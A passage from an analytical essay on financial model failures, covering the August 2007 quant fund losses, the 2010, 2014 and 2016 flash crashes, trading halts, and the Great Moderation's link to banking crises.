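| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

Judged by the rule's volatility in 2006, the loss from Tuesday to Thursday was 7.6 standard deviations and Friday's gain was 11.4.

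Friday's rebound helped only funds that still held their positions. A fund that began Tuesday with $100 and kept its leverage at 8 would have had about $75 on Thursday night and $93 on Friday night. If it had halved its positions before Friday, it would have recovered only to about $84. Many managers probably did cut back, either by choice or because they had reached their lenders' limits. Each was protecting a single fund, but their combined sales added to the losses.

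Press reports show that real funds suffered similar damage. A Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August, and Tykhe Capital's largest fund was down about 20%. The Wall Street Journal reported that Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund had lost more than 30% in a week. On 13 August, Goldman announced that it and a group of outside investors would put $3 billion into the fund. "This is not a rescue," its chief financial officer, David Viniar, told reporters, according to Euromoney's *Monday August 13*.

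### When the selling began

In a second paper, also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) looked more closely at the timing. They built five portfolios, each based on one well-known published factor. Three of the factors measured how cheap a share was relative to the company's book value, earnings or cash flow, and two measured how much the company's share price or earnings had risen. Each portfolio bought the top tenth of S&P 1500 shares by its factor and shorted the bottom tenth.

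The portfolios of cheap shares began to drift down in July. By early August, the five factors together explained more than 10% of the differences in trading activity between shares. Before July, they had not explained more than 5% on any day that year. One would expect this if somebody was closing portfolios built from these factors.

To find the hours when the selling was heaviest, Khandani and Lo used records of about 805 million trades from July to September. They applied a reversal rule every five minutes, so a run of losses meant that some shares were under steady pressure. They identified two bursts of selling:

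- On Wednesday 1 August, selling began at about 10:45am and ended by about 11:30am.
- On Monday 6 August, it began when the market opened and lasted until about 1pm. Financial shares were among the worst affected.

Such selling could be invisible in daily prices. Shares of Radian, a mortgage insurer, opened at $23.27 on 6 August and closed at $23.23, but fell as low as $17.44 in between. By chance alone, the five-minute rule should lose money on a share in about 8 of the day's 76 intervals, but it lost money on Radian in 35.

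The dates are less certain than the clock times suggest, because Khandani and Lo found the start of each burst partly by looking at charts. More than one fund may have been selling, since the portfolios sold on 1 August and 6 August seem to have differed. Both sets apparently included shares that were cheap relative to book value and short positions in companies with rising earnings. But the portfolios sold on 1 August seem to have shorted shares with rising prices, while those sold on 6 August held them.

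### The missing buyers

The worst losses began two days after the second burst of selling. On 8 and 9 August, most of the factors explained no more of the trading than they had earlier in the week, so heavier selling by factor funds does not easily account for the larger losses. Khandani and Lo suggest that market makers, who normally take the other side of trades, had withdrawn some of their capital.

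By 2007, hedge funds did much of the market making. Official market makers on the New York Stock Exchange had a duty to keep trading, but hedge funds could stop whenever they liked. The five-minute rule usually made about 0.05% per trade. It lost slightly on 6 and 7 August, and these funds may have taken the losses as a sign that a large liquidation was under way. On 8 August it lost 0.19% per trade.

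Liquidity had been shrinking since July. Khandani and Lo estimated that by 26 July, a trade of $5,000 moved a share's price as much as a trade of about $353,000 had on 2 July. The exact ratio depends heavily on their assumption that price impact rises with the logarithm of a trade's size. Anyone still able to buy could profit from the shortage of liquidity. A portfolio built by the daily reversal rule on 8 August and held for five days would have gained 8.2% without extra leverage.

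### Why the losses point to crowding

A fund that closes a market-neutral portfolio buys about as much as it sells, so its trades can ruin similar funds without moving the S&P 500. If ordinary investors had been selling on Tuesday and Wednesday, the index should have fallen, but it did not fall until Thursday. Khandani and Lo think ordinary share funds had begun to cut their risk by then, but investors were also reacting to the French bank BNP Paribas, which had stopped withdrawals from three funds with mortgage investments.

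The losses were also largest among mid-sized companies, where such funds probably did most of their trading. Small companies' shares are hard to trade in bulk, and the reversal rule earned little on the largest companies. When Khandani and Lo divided the market into ten groups by company size, the rule made money on the smallest companies on all three bad days. It lost 9.3% on the fourth-smallest group and 3.5% on the largest.

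Much of the price movement reversed on Friday, whereas bad news about the companies would probably have changed their prices for longer. Goldman's analysts blamed forced selling and limited liquidity rather than company news, according to The New York Times' *The Quants Explain Disaster* (2007). Goldman had an interest in describing its fund's losses as temporary, but the rebound supports its account.

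### More leverage for the same return

The reversal rule had become much less profitable. Before trading costs, it earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, 0.57% in 1998 and 0.15% in 2006. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline to several causes, including competition, better trading technology and calmer markets. By the start of 2007, one database listed more than $160 billion in funds that traded shares both long and short.

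A fund with leverage of 2 in 1998 would have needed almost 8 in 2006 to earn the same return, and almost 9 in 2007. These figures don't show how much funds actually borrowed. Khandani and Lo say leverage of between 4 and 10 was quite common, but they had no access to the funds' borrowing records.

Lower measured risk can explain only part of such an increase in leverage. The rule's daily standard deviation fell from 0.84% in 1998 to 0.52% in 2006. A fund that kept its measured risk constant, as under a VaR limit, could have raised its leverage from 2 to about 3.2. Raising it to 8 would have more than doubled the daily risk to its capital.

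Khandani and Lo do see a connection with measured risk, however. Funds that buy falling shares and sell rising ones smooth prices, and managers can then use the low volatility to justify more borrowing. Competition also pushes funds to borrow more, as it did in the simulation by Thurner and colleagues, and no fund has much reason to hold back alone.

### The "25-standard deviation" remark

Viniar blamed the losses on several days of "25-standard deviation moves". If daily returns follow a bell curve, the chance of a loss larger than *k* standard deviations is, for large *k*, roughly

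*P* = e^(−*k*²/2) / (*k*√(2π))

For *k* = 25, this gives a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸, or one day in roughly 10¹³⁵ years, as Dowd and colleagues calculated. If days are independent, the chance of two such days in a row is about 1 in 10²⁷⁵.

As with LTCM's "ten-sigma" loss, such odds are evidence against the model, which may have greatly underestimated volatility. If volatility that week was ten times Goldman's estimate, a "25-sigma" loss would be a 2.5-sigma loss, which occurs about once in 160 trading days.

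The bell curve may also be the wrong shape. The chance of a 25-sigma loss depends on how fat the distribution's tails are. Dowd and colleagues argue that fatter tails would still leave that chance too small to matter, but under Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of extreme returns, such a loss occurs about once in 300 years. Several in a row would still be almost impossible unless large losses tend to follow one another, as they do when one fund's sales force others to sell.

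Haldane (2009), then a Bank of England official, offered a shorter explanation in *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*: "the model was wrong". He blamed risk models that relied on data from an unusually calm decade. Judged by British share returns in that decade, the crash of October 1987 would count as a 6.5-sigma month. The number of sigmas therefore depends partly on which years a bank uses to estimate volatility.

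The worst day in Khandani and Lo's simulation was a loss of about 5.5 standard deviations. Leverage doesn't affect this figure, because it multiplies the loss and the standard deviation equally. Viniar's much larger number may reflect Goldman's particular positions or a very low estimate of their volatility. He later said that the experience "makes you reassess how big the extreme moves can be".

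### Who sold first

Nobody outside the funds knows who started the selling. Khandani and Lo "hypothesize" that it was a large fund or bank trading desk that had lost money on mortgages and sold shares because they were easier to sell. They also consider that several managers may have separately decided to reduce their leverage, without realising how many others held the same shares. In that case, the funds' own caution would have set off the losses, without any lender forcing a sale.

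Khandani and Lo call their conclusions speculative and tentative. In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. A year later they doubted this, because those people may have seen only their own part of the market. Trading volumes, the pattern of losses and the rebound are fairly strong evidence that funds were closing similar portfolios, but the evidence about why the first fund sold is much weaker.

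### Better models or more competition

It is unclear whether the funds' forecasting models had improved. Neither paper compares an old model with a new one, and the reversal rule used the same formula throughout. Trading systems had become faster and cheaper to run, which counts as an improvement if "better" includes reacting faster. But faster trading doesn't show that the funds' forecasts or risk estimates had become more accurate.

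The funds had changed their behaviour, though not necessarily because they trusted their models more. Better technology made it practical to trade thousands of shares a day, which probably helped attract more money and more imitators. As profits shrank, funds had a reason to borrow more even if their confidence in the models stayed the same. On this account, technology contributed to the crowding, but competition explains the leverage at least as well as better models do.

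The closest available comparison is 21 August 1998, when LTCM lost $550 million but the reversal rule would have gained 1.04%. The strategy had become more vulnerable by 2007, but too much had changed to identify a single cause. More money was following similar rules, leverage was probably higher, and more firms held both shares and risky debt, so losses on one could force them to sell the other. Leverage alone makes a large difference, since from Tuesday to Thursday the same rule lost about 7% at a leverage of 2 and about 25% at a leverage of 8.

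The harm to the wider hedge-fund industry was small. An index of market-neutral share funds fell by only 0.39% over the whole of August, though this may understate the damage because the figure includes the rebound and hedge-fund databases rely on voluntary reports. Khandani and Lo suggest that occasional weeks like this may be unavoidable for strategies that earn small, steady profits the rest of the time. Investors could reasonably accept such losses if they knew about the risk, but few seem to have realised before August 2007 how crowded these strategies had become.

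## Flash crashes in automated markets

In a flash crash, traders who normally buy what others have to sell can withdraw within minutes or even seconds, rather than over a few days as they did in August 2007. Prices move sharply without news that could justify it, then mostly return to where they started. Official inquiries have examined three such events, in American share-index futures on 6 May 2010, US government bonds on 15 October 2014 and the pound on 7 October 2016.

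### How an automated market works

Most electronic exchanges keep an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at particular prices. For example:

| Price | Contracts buyers want | Contracts sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| 100.50 | | 400 |
| 100.25 | | 200 |
| 100.00 | 200 | |
| 99.75 | 300 | |
| 99.50 | 500 | |

The spread is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, here 0.25. Depth is the number of contracts that traders are offering to buy or sell. Someone who sells 600 contracts at once gets 100.00 for the first 200, 99.75 for the next 300 and 99.50 for the last 100. If every buyer wanted only a fifth as many contracts, there would be orders to buy only 200 in total, and the same sale would use them all up. The spread would still be 0.25, so the market would look just as healthy to anyone trading a few contracts.

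Market makers supply many of these orders. They offer to buy at a slightly lower price than they offer to sell, and they earn the difference. They try to hold few contracts because they lose money on them if the price falls. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second, now do much of this work, often with no duty to keep trading.

An execution algorithm is a program that splits a large order into small ones to avoid emptying the order book all at once. It counts as a model because it turns market data into decisions about how much to trade and when.

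### The crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that was then worth about $50,000. Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated it together. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the regulators' main findings, which give this sequence in New York time:

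| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32pm | A mutual fund company starts an algorithm to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in its shares. |
| 2:32 to 2:45pm | The algorithm sells about 35,000 contracts. Some traders buy the cheap futures and sell shares, which spreads the fall to the stock market. |
| 2:45:28pm | Buyers' orders total fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the depth that morning. An automatic safeguard pauses trading for five seconds. |
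| 2:45:33pm | Trading resumes, and the futures soon begin to recover. |
| 2:40 to 3:00pm | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40pm. |
| 3:08pm | The futures are almost back to their earlier price. |

Between 2pm and 3pm, the futures ranged from 1,056 to 1,143.75, a difference of almost 8%, according to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), the head of the company that owns the exchange. The stock exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades (PLANSPONSOR, *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*).

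The algorithm aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Over the previous three days, an average of about 5,900 contracts had traded each minute. At that pace, the algorithm would have sold about 530 a minute and taken more than two hours to finish. But trading had become much heavier, so the algorithm sold about 2,600 a minute before the pause.

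Trading can be heavy even when there are few willing buyers. The regulators found that, in about the last 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Mostly they were passing the same contracts among themselves. Kyle (2014), in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, points out that this extra volume made the algorithm sell faster.

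A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose other traders exchange *B* contracts a minute for their own reasons, and fast traders resell each contract from the algorithm *k* times. If the algorithm's sales settle at a steady rate of *S* contracts a minute, then

*S* = 0.09[*B* + (1 + *k*)*S*], so *S* = 0.09*B*/[1 − 0.09(1 + *k*)]

If *B* is 10,000 and nobody resells, the algorithm sells about 990 contracts a minute. With five resales per contract, it sells about 1,960. With 11 or more, sales never reach a steady rate and keep growing until the order runs out.

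### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records that identify the accounts on both sides of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. More than 15,000 accounts traded. The researchers classed an account as a middleman if it met three conditions over the three days before the crash:

- It traded at least ten contracts on at least one day.
- Its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of its daily trading volume.
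- During the day, its position typically stayed within 0.5% of its daily volume from where it ended.

The 16 busiest middlemen, classed as high-frequency traders, accounted for 34% of trading before the crash and 29% on the day of the crash. The other middlemen, about 190 on an average day, were classed as market makers.

These 16 traders bought as prices fell, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The market makers never held more than 1,500. During the decline, long-term investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. Most of these extra contracts were bought by traders who could hold larger positions, probably because they were selling shares at the same time.

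Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped much further. The market makers held their contracts until after the pause.

Kirilenko and colleagues compared each group's holdings with prices second by second to find out whether high-frequency traders had changed their behaviour. While prices were falling, the relationship between these traders' holdings and prices was much the same as on the previous three days, but the relationship for market makers changed.

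Even on ordinary days, high-frequency traders behaved differently from traditional market makers. Market makers tended to buy as prices fell, whereas high-frequency traders tended to buy as prices rose and sell as they fell. High-frequency traders also often took the last contracts on offer before a price changed. Before the crash, they made 34% of the purchases at sellers' best price, but 58% of the last 100 before that price rose. Immediately after the rise, their share dropped to 15%. Kirilenko and colleagues think this fits "quote sniping", in which fast traders take slower traders' offers before those traders can update them.

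Kyle argues that the high-frequency traders' holdings were too small for them to have caused the crash or prevented it. There is strong evidence that they didn't suddenly panic or change strategy. But the same behaviour can do more harm when the order book is nearly empty. A sale of 2,000 contracts is small compared with the depth that morning, but it is almost twice the number of contracts buyers were still bidding for when trading paused. The records also leave out orders that never led to a trade, so they can't show how many offers to buy the high-frequency traders had cancelled.

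### Disputes about the cause

According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, press reports named the seller as the fund company Waddell & Reed, which denied that its trades had disrupted the market. Duffy told the Senate that the futures market had worked properly, noting that the spread was at its minimum of 0.25 points for most of the hour around the crash. But a spread can stay narrow even when the market has lost depth. The 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume, but that isn't very reassuring, for the same reason.

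Researchers have also disagreed about how the algorithm sold. The data company Nanex argued that it only placed offers and waited for buyers, which would have put less direct pressure on prices. The economists Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which accept the best price available. Another study, by Easley and colleagues, found that market makers were already facing an unusually high risk of trading with better-informed people hours before the sale began.

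In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large E-mini sell orders that he meant to cancel. This tactic, known legally as spoofing, makes it look as if many people want to sell. Sarao had used it on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the following year. The original inquiry hadn't mentioned him. His orders may have made the order book more lopsided, but the 75,000-contract sale may still have played an important role. It is the best-documented trigger, though it might have done little damage in a calmer market.

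### Government bonds in 2014 and the pound in 2016

The later events had no comparable seller.

| | Share futures, 2010 | US government bonds, 2014 | Pound against the dollar, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest move | Prices fell almost 8% | 10-year yield fell 0.16 percentage points | Fell 9% to 10% |
| Time taken | About 36 minutes, including the recovery | 12 minutes, including the recovery | About 40 seconds, mostly reversed within ten minutes |
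| Official finding | A large automatic sale in a thin market | No single cause | Several causes, including the time of day |

On 15 October 2014, weak American retail sales figures came out at 8:30am. The 10-year Treasury yield fell by 0.11 percentage points within 25 minutes, although past reactions suggested a fall of about 0.02. The sharpest move came an hour later, with no further news. Between 9:33 and 9:39am, the yield dropped from 2.02% to 1.86% as bond prices jumped. By 9:45am it had almost recovered.

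The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015), written with four other public bodies, found no large trade or change in investors' positions that could explain those 12 minutes. Trading never stopped, and volume was six to ten times its usual level, but the order book was only about a fifth as deep as average for that time of day.

Banks and high-frequency traders had both cut back on the liquidity they supplied. The banks widened their spreads and for a time offered almost no bonds for sale in the cash market. The fast traders kept their spreads narrow but offered smaller amounts. They also made many of the trades that moved prices, and their share of trading in the 10-year bond rose to almost three-quarters while prices were climbing. Some fast traders were probably supplying liquidity while others were using it up.

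Many investors had also bet on higher interest rates. As rates fell, they closed these bets by buying, which pushed rates down further. In the inquiry's view, this helps explain the movement over the whole day, but not the sudden reversal at 9:39am.

On 7 October 2016, the pound lost nearly a tenth of its value against the dollar in about 40 seconds, according to *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018). It was early morning in Asia, when few people trade the pound.

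*The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, attributes much of the pound's fall to the time of day and to trading that followed mechanical rules. Traders who had sold protection against a fall in the pound had to sell pounds as it fell, much as portfolio insurers had to sell shares in 1987. The BIS press release on the inquiry also mentions stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. Such selling could turn a small fall into a large one, but it doesn't explain what started the fall.

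Most of the trades in the 2016 sterling flash crash were small, but there were a great many for a normally quiet hour, according to Central Banking's *BoE paper scrutinises 2016 sterling flash crash*. The number of trades was therefore a poor guide to how much the market could absorb, as it had been in the 2010 flash crash.

### Evidence that fast traders usually help

Three famous failures are weak evidence of how high-frequency traders normally behave. *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) studied many sudden moves in shares on the Nasdaq exchange. On average, high-frequency traders supplied liquidity during these moves, buying when others were selling heavily and selling when others were buying. The study found little evidence that they caused the moves.

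However, high-frequency traders helped in this way only when single shares moved. When several shares moved sharply at once, they took more liquidity than they supplied. A firm can buy one falling share if the rest of its holdings are safe, but it may reach its limits if all its holdings fall together. That would fit the small inventories that Kirilenko and colleagues found in 2010.

Kirilenko and colleagues also point out a weakness in studies that use only Nasdaq data. In late 2010, Nasdaq handled about a third of the trading in the shares listed there, so a firm buying on Nasdaq could have been selling the same shares elsewhere.

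### What trading halts can do

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading after a large price move. During the five-second pause in 2010, traders could place or cancel orders but no trades took place, so buyers had a chance to return. Prices steadied when trading resumed.

Many individual shares kept falling after the futures began to recover, as stop-loss orders met few buyers. This suggests that the pause helped the futures recover. But the E-mini trades on a single exchange while American shares trade on many, which could also explain the difference.

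Regulators responded with a trial rule for shares in the S&P 500. If a share's price rose or fell by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes, as PLANSPONSOR reported. On 24 August 2015, a later version of the rule triggered almost 1,300 halts in 471 shares and funds. Traders normally value an exchange-traded fund from the prices of the shares it owns. With some of those shares halted, they had fewer current prices to use, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

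Halting a whole market avoids this problem but can create another. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four days. The second time, prices reached the 7% limit within minutes of trading resuming after the 15-minute halt, and the authorities suspended the rule.

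*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show why a trading halt might make a fall in prices worse. In the model, investors who expect a halt want to sell before trading stops. This lowers prices and makes them more volatile, so the market is more likely to reach the limit that triggers the halt. The effect grows stronger as prices approach that limit.

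Trading on American share markets stopped for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020, each time after the S&P 500 fell by 7%. On three of those days the index closed lower than at the halt, with losses of 7.6%, 9.5% and 12% for the day. On the fourth it recovered slightly and closed down 5.2%. These figures don't show whether the halts worked, because the spread of Covid-19 gave investors good reason to sell. A pause can give buyers time to return after a brief loss of liquidity, but it can't reverse a fall in what shares are worth.

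### Crude rules in a fast market

The first step of the general claim does not hold for the seller in 2010, because its selling algorithm was not a better model than the one before it. The regulators found that the same fund company had earlier made a similarly large sale, trading partly by hand and partly with algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May 2010.

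Automated market making fits that step better, because computers react faster than people. By 2015, spreads in the US government bond market were very low by historical standards, and by many measures liquidity was as good as it had ever been. High-frequency traders had taken over most of the trading between dealers. But better technology may not be the only reason banks had retreated, because the US Treasury also mentions their rising costs.

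There is less evidence that trust in automation changed how investors behaved. A seller who sets no limit on price seems to assume there will be buyers, but none of these studies measured what sellers believed. The evidence of a thin buffer is clearer. The 16 high-frequency traders in the E-mini handled a third of all trading while holding at most about $200 million of contracts. They could do this because they expected to resell within seconds or minutes. These holdings, like a just-in-time factory's small stocks, offer little protection when buyers or sellers withdraw.

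The U.S. Department of the Treasury asks whether markets get better average liquidity in exchange for rare but severe bursts of volatility, but it doesn't answer the question. The damage so far has been modest. The BIS inquiry found that flash events had generally been short and had not immediately threatened financial stability, though it warned that they could undermine confidence in markets. The crash of 1987 happened without high-frequency traders, and share prices took about two years to recover.

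The fund company's earlier sale is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. It took place in 2009 or early 2010, when the E-mini market was already fully electronic, and it didn't cause a crash. Conditions were more volatile on 6 May, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that a fast market could absorb an order of this size if the seller paid attention to price.

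## The Great Moderation and other long calm periods

From the mid-1980s to 2007, the American economy grew much more steadily than in the previous two decades. Economists call this period the Great Moderation. It ended with what was then the deepest recession since the Second World War. A common view is that the calm helped cause the crash, because central bankers thought they had learned to manage the economy and banks thought lending had become safer.

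### What became calmer

Economists usually measure an economy's volatility by the standard deviation of growth in GDP, its total output. Stock and Watson (2002), in *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?*, put this standard deviation at 2.7% for 1960 to 1983 and 1.6% for 1984 to 2001. If growth had averaged 3% throughout and followed a bell curve, output would have shrunk in about 13% of years in the first period and 3% in the second.

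In his speech *The Great Moderation*, Bernanke (2004), then a Federal Reserve governor, cited an estimate that the variability of inflation had fallen by about two-thirds. He also counted only two recessions since 1984, both fairly mild, compared with four in the fifteen years before.

The change seems to have been sudden. In *Output fluctuations in the United States*, McConnell and Perez-Quiros dated it to the first quarter of 1984 and found no similar change at that time in the other G7 countries. In *Has the Business Cycle Changed?*, Stock and Watson (2003) later found that volatility had fallen in those countries too, but at different times.

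### Policy, inventories and luck

Bernanke gave much of the credit to better monetary policy. He argued that central bankers in the late 1960s and the 1970s misunderstood the economy. Many thought that slightly higher inflation would permanently lower unemployment, and that unemployment of 4% or less was easy to sustain. They also blamed inflation on unions and oil prices rather than on their own decisions.

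These beliefs made them slow to raise interest rates. Suppose inflation rises from 3% to 5%. A central bank that adds 0.8 points to its interest rate for each point of inflation will raise the rate by 1.6 points. The real interest rate, which is the rate minus inflation, then falls by 0.4 points, which encourages spending and pushes prices up further. If the bank instead adds 1.5 points for each point of inflation, the real rate rises by one point. Bernanke cited research that estimated the Federal Reserve's response at less than one point for each point of inflation before 1979 and well over one point afterwards.

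Tougher policy on inflation doesn't explain everything, however. In standard theory, a central bank that already sets policy as well as it can is able to make inflation steadier only by making output less steady. For example, an oil shock raises prices and cuts output, and raising interest rates in response would limit the rise in prices but deepen the fall in output. Yet both output and inflation became steadier after 1984. Either earlier policy was poor enough that both could improve at once, or the economy itself had become easier to manage.

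One possible reason is that companies had learned to manage with smaller stocks of goods. Suppose a factory sells 100 machines a month and keeps two months' sales in stock. If sales fall to 95, it needs 190 machines in stock instead of 200, so it makes only 85 that month. A 5% fall in sales has caused a 15% fall in production. If the factory kept only half a month's sales in stock, production would fall by 7.5%.

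McConnell and Perez-Quiros found that the whole decline in volatility came from durable goods, such as cars and machinery. They saw no sign of greater stability in services, construction or other goods. A later version of *Output fluctuations in the United States* adds that the share of durable goods output going into inventories changed at about the same time. But Stock and Watson found that the decline was widespread across sectors. Bernanke also cited a review of this research by McCarthy and Zakrajsek, who concluded that better inventory management had reinforced the decline but was not its ultimate cause.

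Financial innovation is another possible explanation, since people who can borrow easily don't have to cut their spending whenever their income falls. Bernanke listed deeper and more sophisticated financial markets among the possible causes but did not test their effect. If this explanation is right, the borrowing that smoothed spending in ordinary years would also have raised leverage, much as better risk sharing does in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model.

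Stock and Watson attributed most of the decline to luck. They estimated that better policy accounted for 20% to 30% of it, and that smaller shocks to productivity and commodity prices accounted for another 20% to 30%. The remaining 40% to 60% came from smaller forecast errors with no known cause, which they also classed as luck. According to Bernanke, they also simulated the years after 1984 with pre-1979 monetary policy and found that inflation would have been clearly worse, but output would have been almost as steady.

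Bernanke replied that economists infer most shocks from whatever their equations fail to explain, so the effects of bad policy can look like bad luck. Research by Barsky and Kilian, for instance, suggests that earlier loose monetary policy made the large oil price rises of the 1970s possible. Bernanke accepted that much of this argument was untested, and that policy may have changed too gradually to explain such a sharp drop in volatility.

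Newer statistical work has not settled the matter. *Disentangling Structural Breaks in Factor Models for Macroeconomic Data* (2023) estimates that the variance of the common forces behind many economic statistics fell by more than 60%. Either smaller shocks or a policy that made the economy respond less to each shock would produce that result.

### Better models or easier years

A forecaster can appear to improve just because the economy becomes calmer. By Stock and Watson's figures, someone who always predicted average growth would have had a typical error of 2.7 percentage points before 1984 and 1.6 afterwards. The error would have fallen by 41% with no change in method. A newer model shows real progress if it beats this simple guess by a wider margin than older models did, or if it beats the older models in the same years.

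There is better evidence that policymakers corrected specific mistakes. Economists have abandoned the idea of a permanent trade-off between inflation and unemployment, and few dispute that policy helped to stabilise inflation. Bernanke also cited Athanasios Orphanides, who argued that the Federal Reserve set interest rates by much the same rule before and after 1979. On that view, the problem in the 1970s was a poor estimate of how much the economy could produce without raising inflation. Better estimates would then count as a better model in the sense of the general claim.

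But this progress concerned inflation and output, not the risk of a banking collapse. A central bank could understand inflation far better than before and still know little about how much money banks could lose before they failed.

### Confidence and warnings before 2008

In his 2003 presidential address to the American Economic Association, Robert Lucas, the economist behind the Lucas critique, declared that the "central problem of depression-prevention" had "been solved, for all practical purposes" (quoted in MR Online's *Bernanke and "The Great Moderation" Four Years Later*). On 20 February 2004, Bernanke said he was optimistic because he was confident that policymakers would remember the lessons of the 1970s. In *Great Moderation*, on 24 February 2006, he described a "virtuous circle" in which stable inflation and stable expectations supported each other and helped keep output and employment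 steady (Bernanke 2006).

Danielsson and Shin criticized risk models in 2002, and Rajan warned about financial managers' incentives in 2005. Bernanke himself said in 2004 that volatility might return to the levels of the 1970s if luck had caused the calm, but he was warning about larger ordinary swings, not a rare collapse after years of steady growth.

### From calm to crisis

The calm could have contributed to the 2008 crisis through banks' estimates of their own risk. In 2005, a bank that estimated loan losses from the previous twenty years would have had no severe American recession in its data. If its losses had varied in proportion to GDP growth, its measured risk would have been 41% lower than before 1984, and the 1/VaR rule would have let it raise its leverage to about 1.7 times the old level. With the weaker response that Adrian and Shin estimated for investment banks, leverage would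 have risen by between 22% and 29%.

However, banks' trading models use market prices, which had not become calmer over the same two decades. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) found in *Learning from History* that stock-market volatility, averaged across countries, was higher from 1985 to 2006 than in any of the earlier periods they compared. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025) reports that shocks to an American financial spread also appear to have been larger after 1980, unlike shocks to output and inflation. American share prices were calm in the last few years before the crisis, but this calm was much shorter than the Great Moderation.

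Banks were therefore more likely to have mistaken calm for safety in their ordinary lending, where losses depend on jobs and incomes. But other causes contributed there too. The default models for subprime mortgages failed partly because lenders had stopped screening borrowers carefully. John Taylor, who devised a well-known rule for setting interest rates, argued in 2011 that policy had become worse by departing from such rules, and that this had helped bring on the recession.

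### Two centuries of banking crises

One crisis can't show whether calm usually leads to trouble. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer collected monthly share prices for 60 countries through 2010, starting in 1800 for the United States and Britain. Their data cover 3,700 country-years and 259 banking crises. They counted a crisis when one or more financial institutions closed, merged or came under public ownership, or when a government gave large-scale help to an important one.

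Volatility for each country and year is the standard deviation of 12 monthly share returns after inflation. It counts as unusually low to the extent that it is below the country's long-run trend, estimated from the data available up to that year. Comparing each country with its own trend allows for large differences between countries. In Turkey, for example, average volatility exceeds 50% a year.

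Measuring low and high volatility separately keeps them from cancelling out in an average. Suppose the trend is 15% and volatility over five years is 12%, 18%, 12%, 18% and 15%. The average equals the trend, which hides the deviations in four of the five years. Measured separately, the shortfall below trend averages 1.2 percentage points over the five years, and so does the excess above it.

Danielsson and colleagues found that volatility below its trend predicted crises, but the overall level of volatility did not, after they controlled for inflation, public debt, income and political institutions. When volatility averaged one percentage point below trend over five years, the chance of a crisis starting in the following year was about one percentage point higher. This is a large effect, since a typical rich country has a banking crisis about once every 37 years, or a 2.7% chance each year.

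The effect was weaker when they averaged over one, two or ten years instead of five. They suggest that people need several years of calm to change their expectations, but eventually come to see the calm as normal and stop taking on more risk.

Low volatility also helped predict crises. Given one year in which a crisis began and one in which none did, a forecast based only on low volatility would rate the crisis year as riskier about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On data from an earlier study of credit booms, the figure was 80% for low volatility alone and 85% with credit growth added.

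Credit appears to be part of the explanation. In 37 countries with data from the 1960s onward, the ratio of lending to GDP was 0.73 points further above its trend for each percentage point that volatility was below its usual level. In 31 countries with data from the 1980s, financial firms' leverage also rose after calm periods, even accounting for the growth in lending. These findings support Minsky's argument and the volatility paradox, though a credit boom can also keep markets calm while banks have ample capital.

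Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer did not find this pattern everywhere. They found no link between volatility and crises from 1800 to 1913, when stock markets were less important and most banks were partnerships. They also found none in 24 rich countries from 1967 to 2006, with either of the two lists of crises they used. They attribute this second result to the small number of crises in the sample, but the sample covers most of the Great Moderation in the countries where people most often blame calm for the crash. Across their full set of countries, low volatility did predict crises between 1985 and 2006.

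The evidence is less clear for unusually high volatility, which did not reliably predict crises in the main analysis. But the estimate was so imprecise that high volatility could be as dangerous as low volatility.

These results make it more plausible that people take greater risks in calm periods. They don't show that better models lead to crises, because the study measured how calm markets were, not how well anyone forecast them.

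### What happened to volatility after 2008

Gadea, Gómez-Loscos and Pérez-Quirós (2018) found in *Great Moderation and Great Recession* that output had not become as volatile after the recession as it was before 1984, which is evidence that the Great Moderation was not an illusion. The blog Conversable Economist (2014) reported similar findings by Jason Furman, then President Obama's chief economic adviser, that short-term swings in GDP, employment and consumption had stayed small after the recession, but swings in inventories had not.

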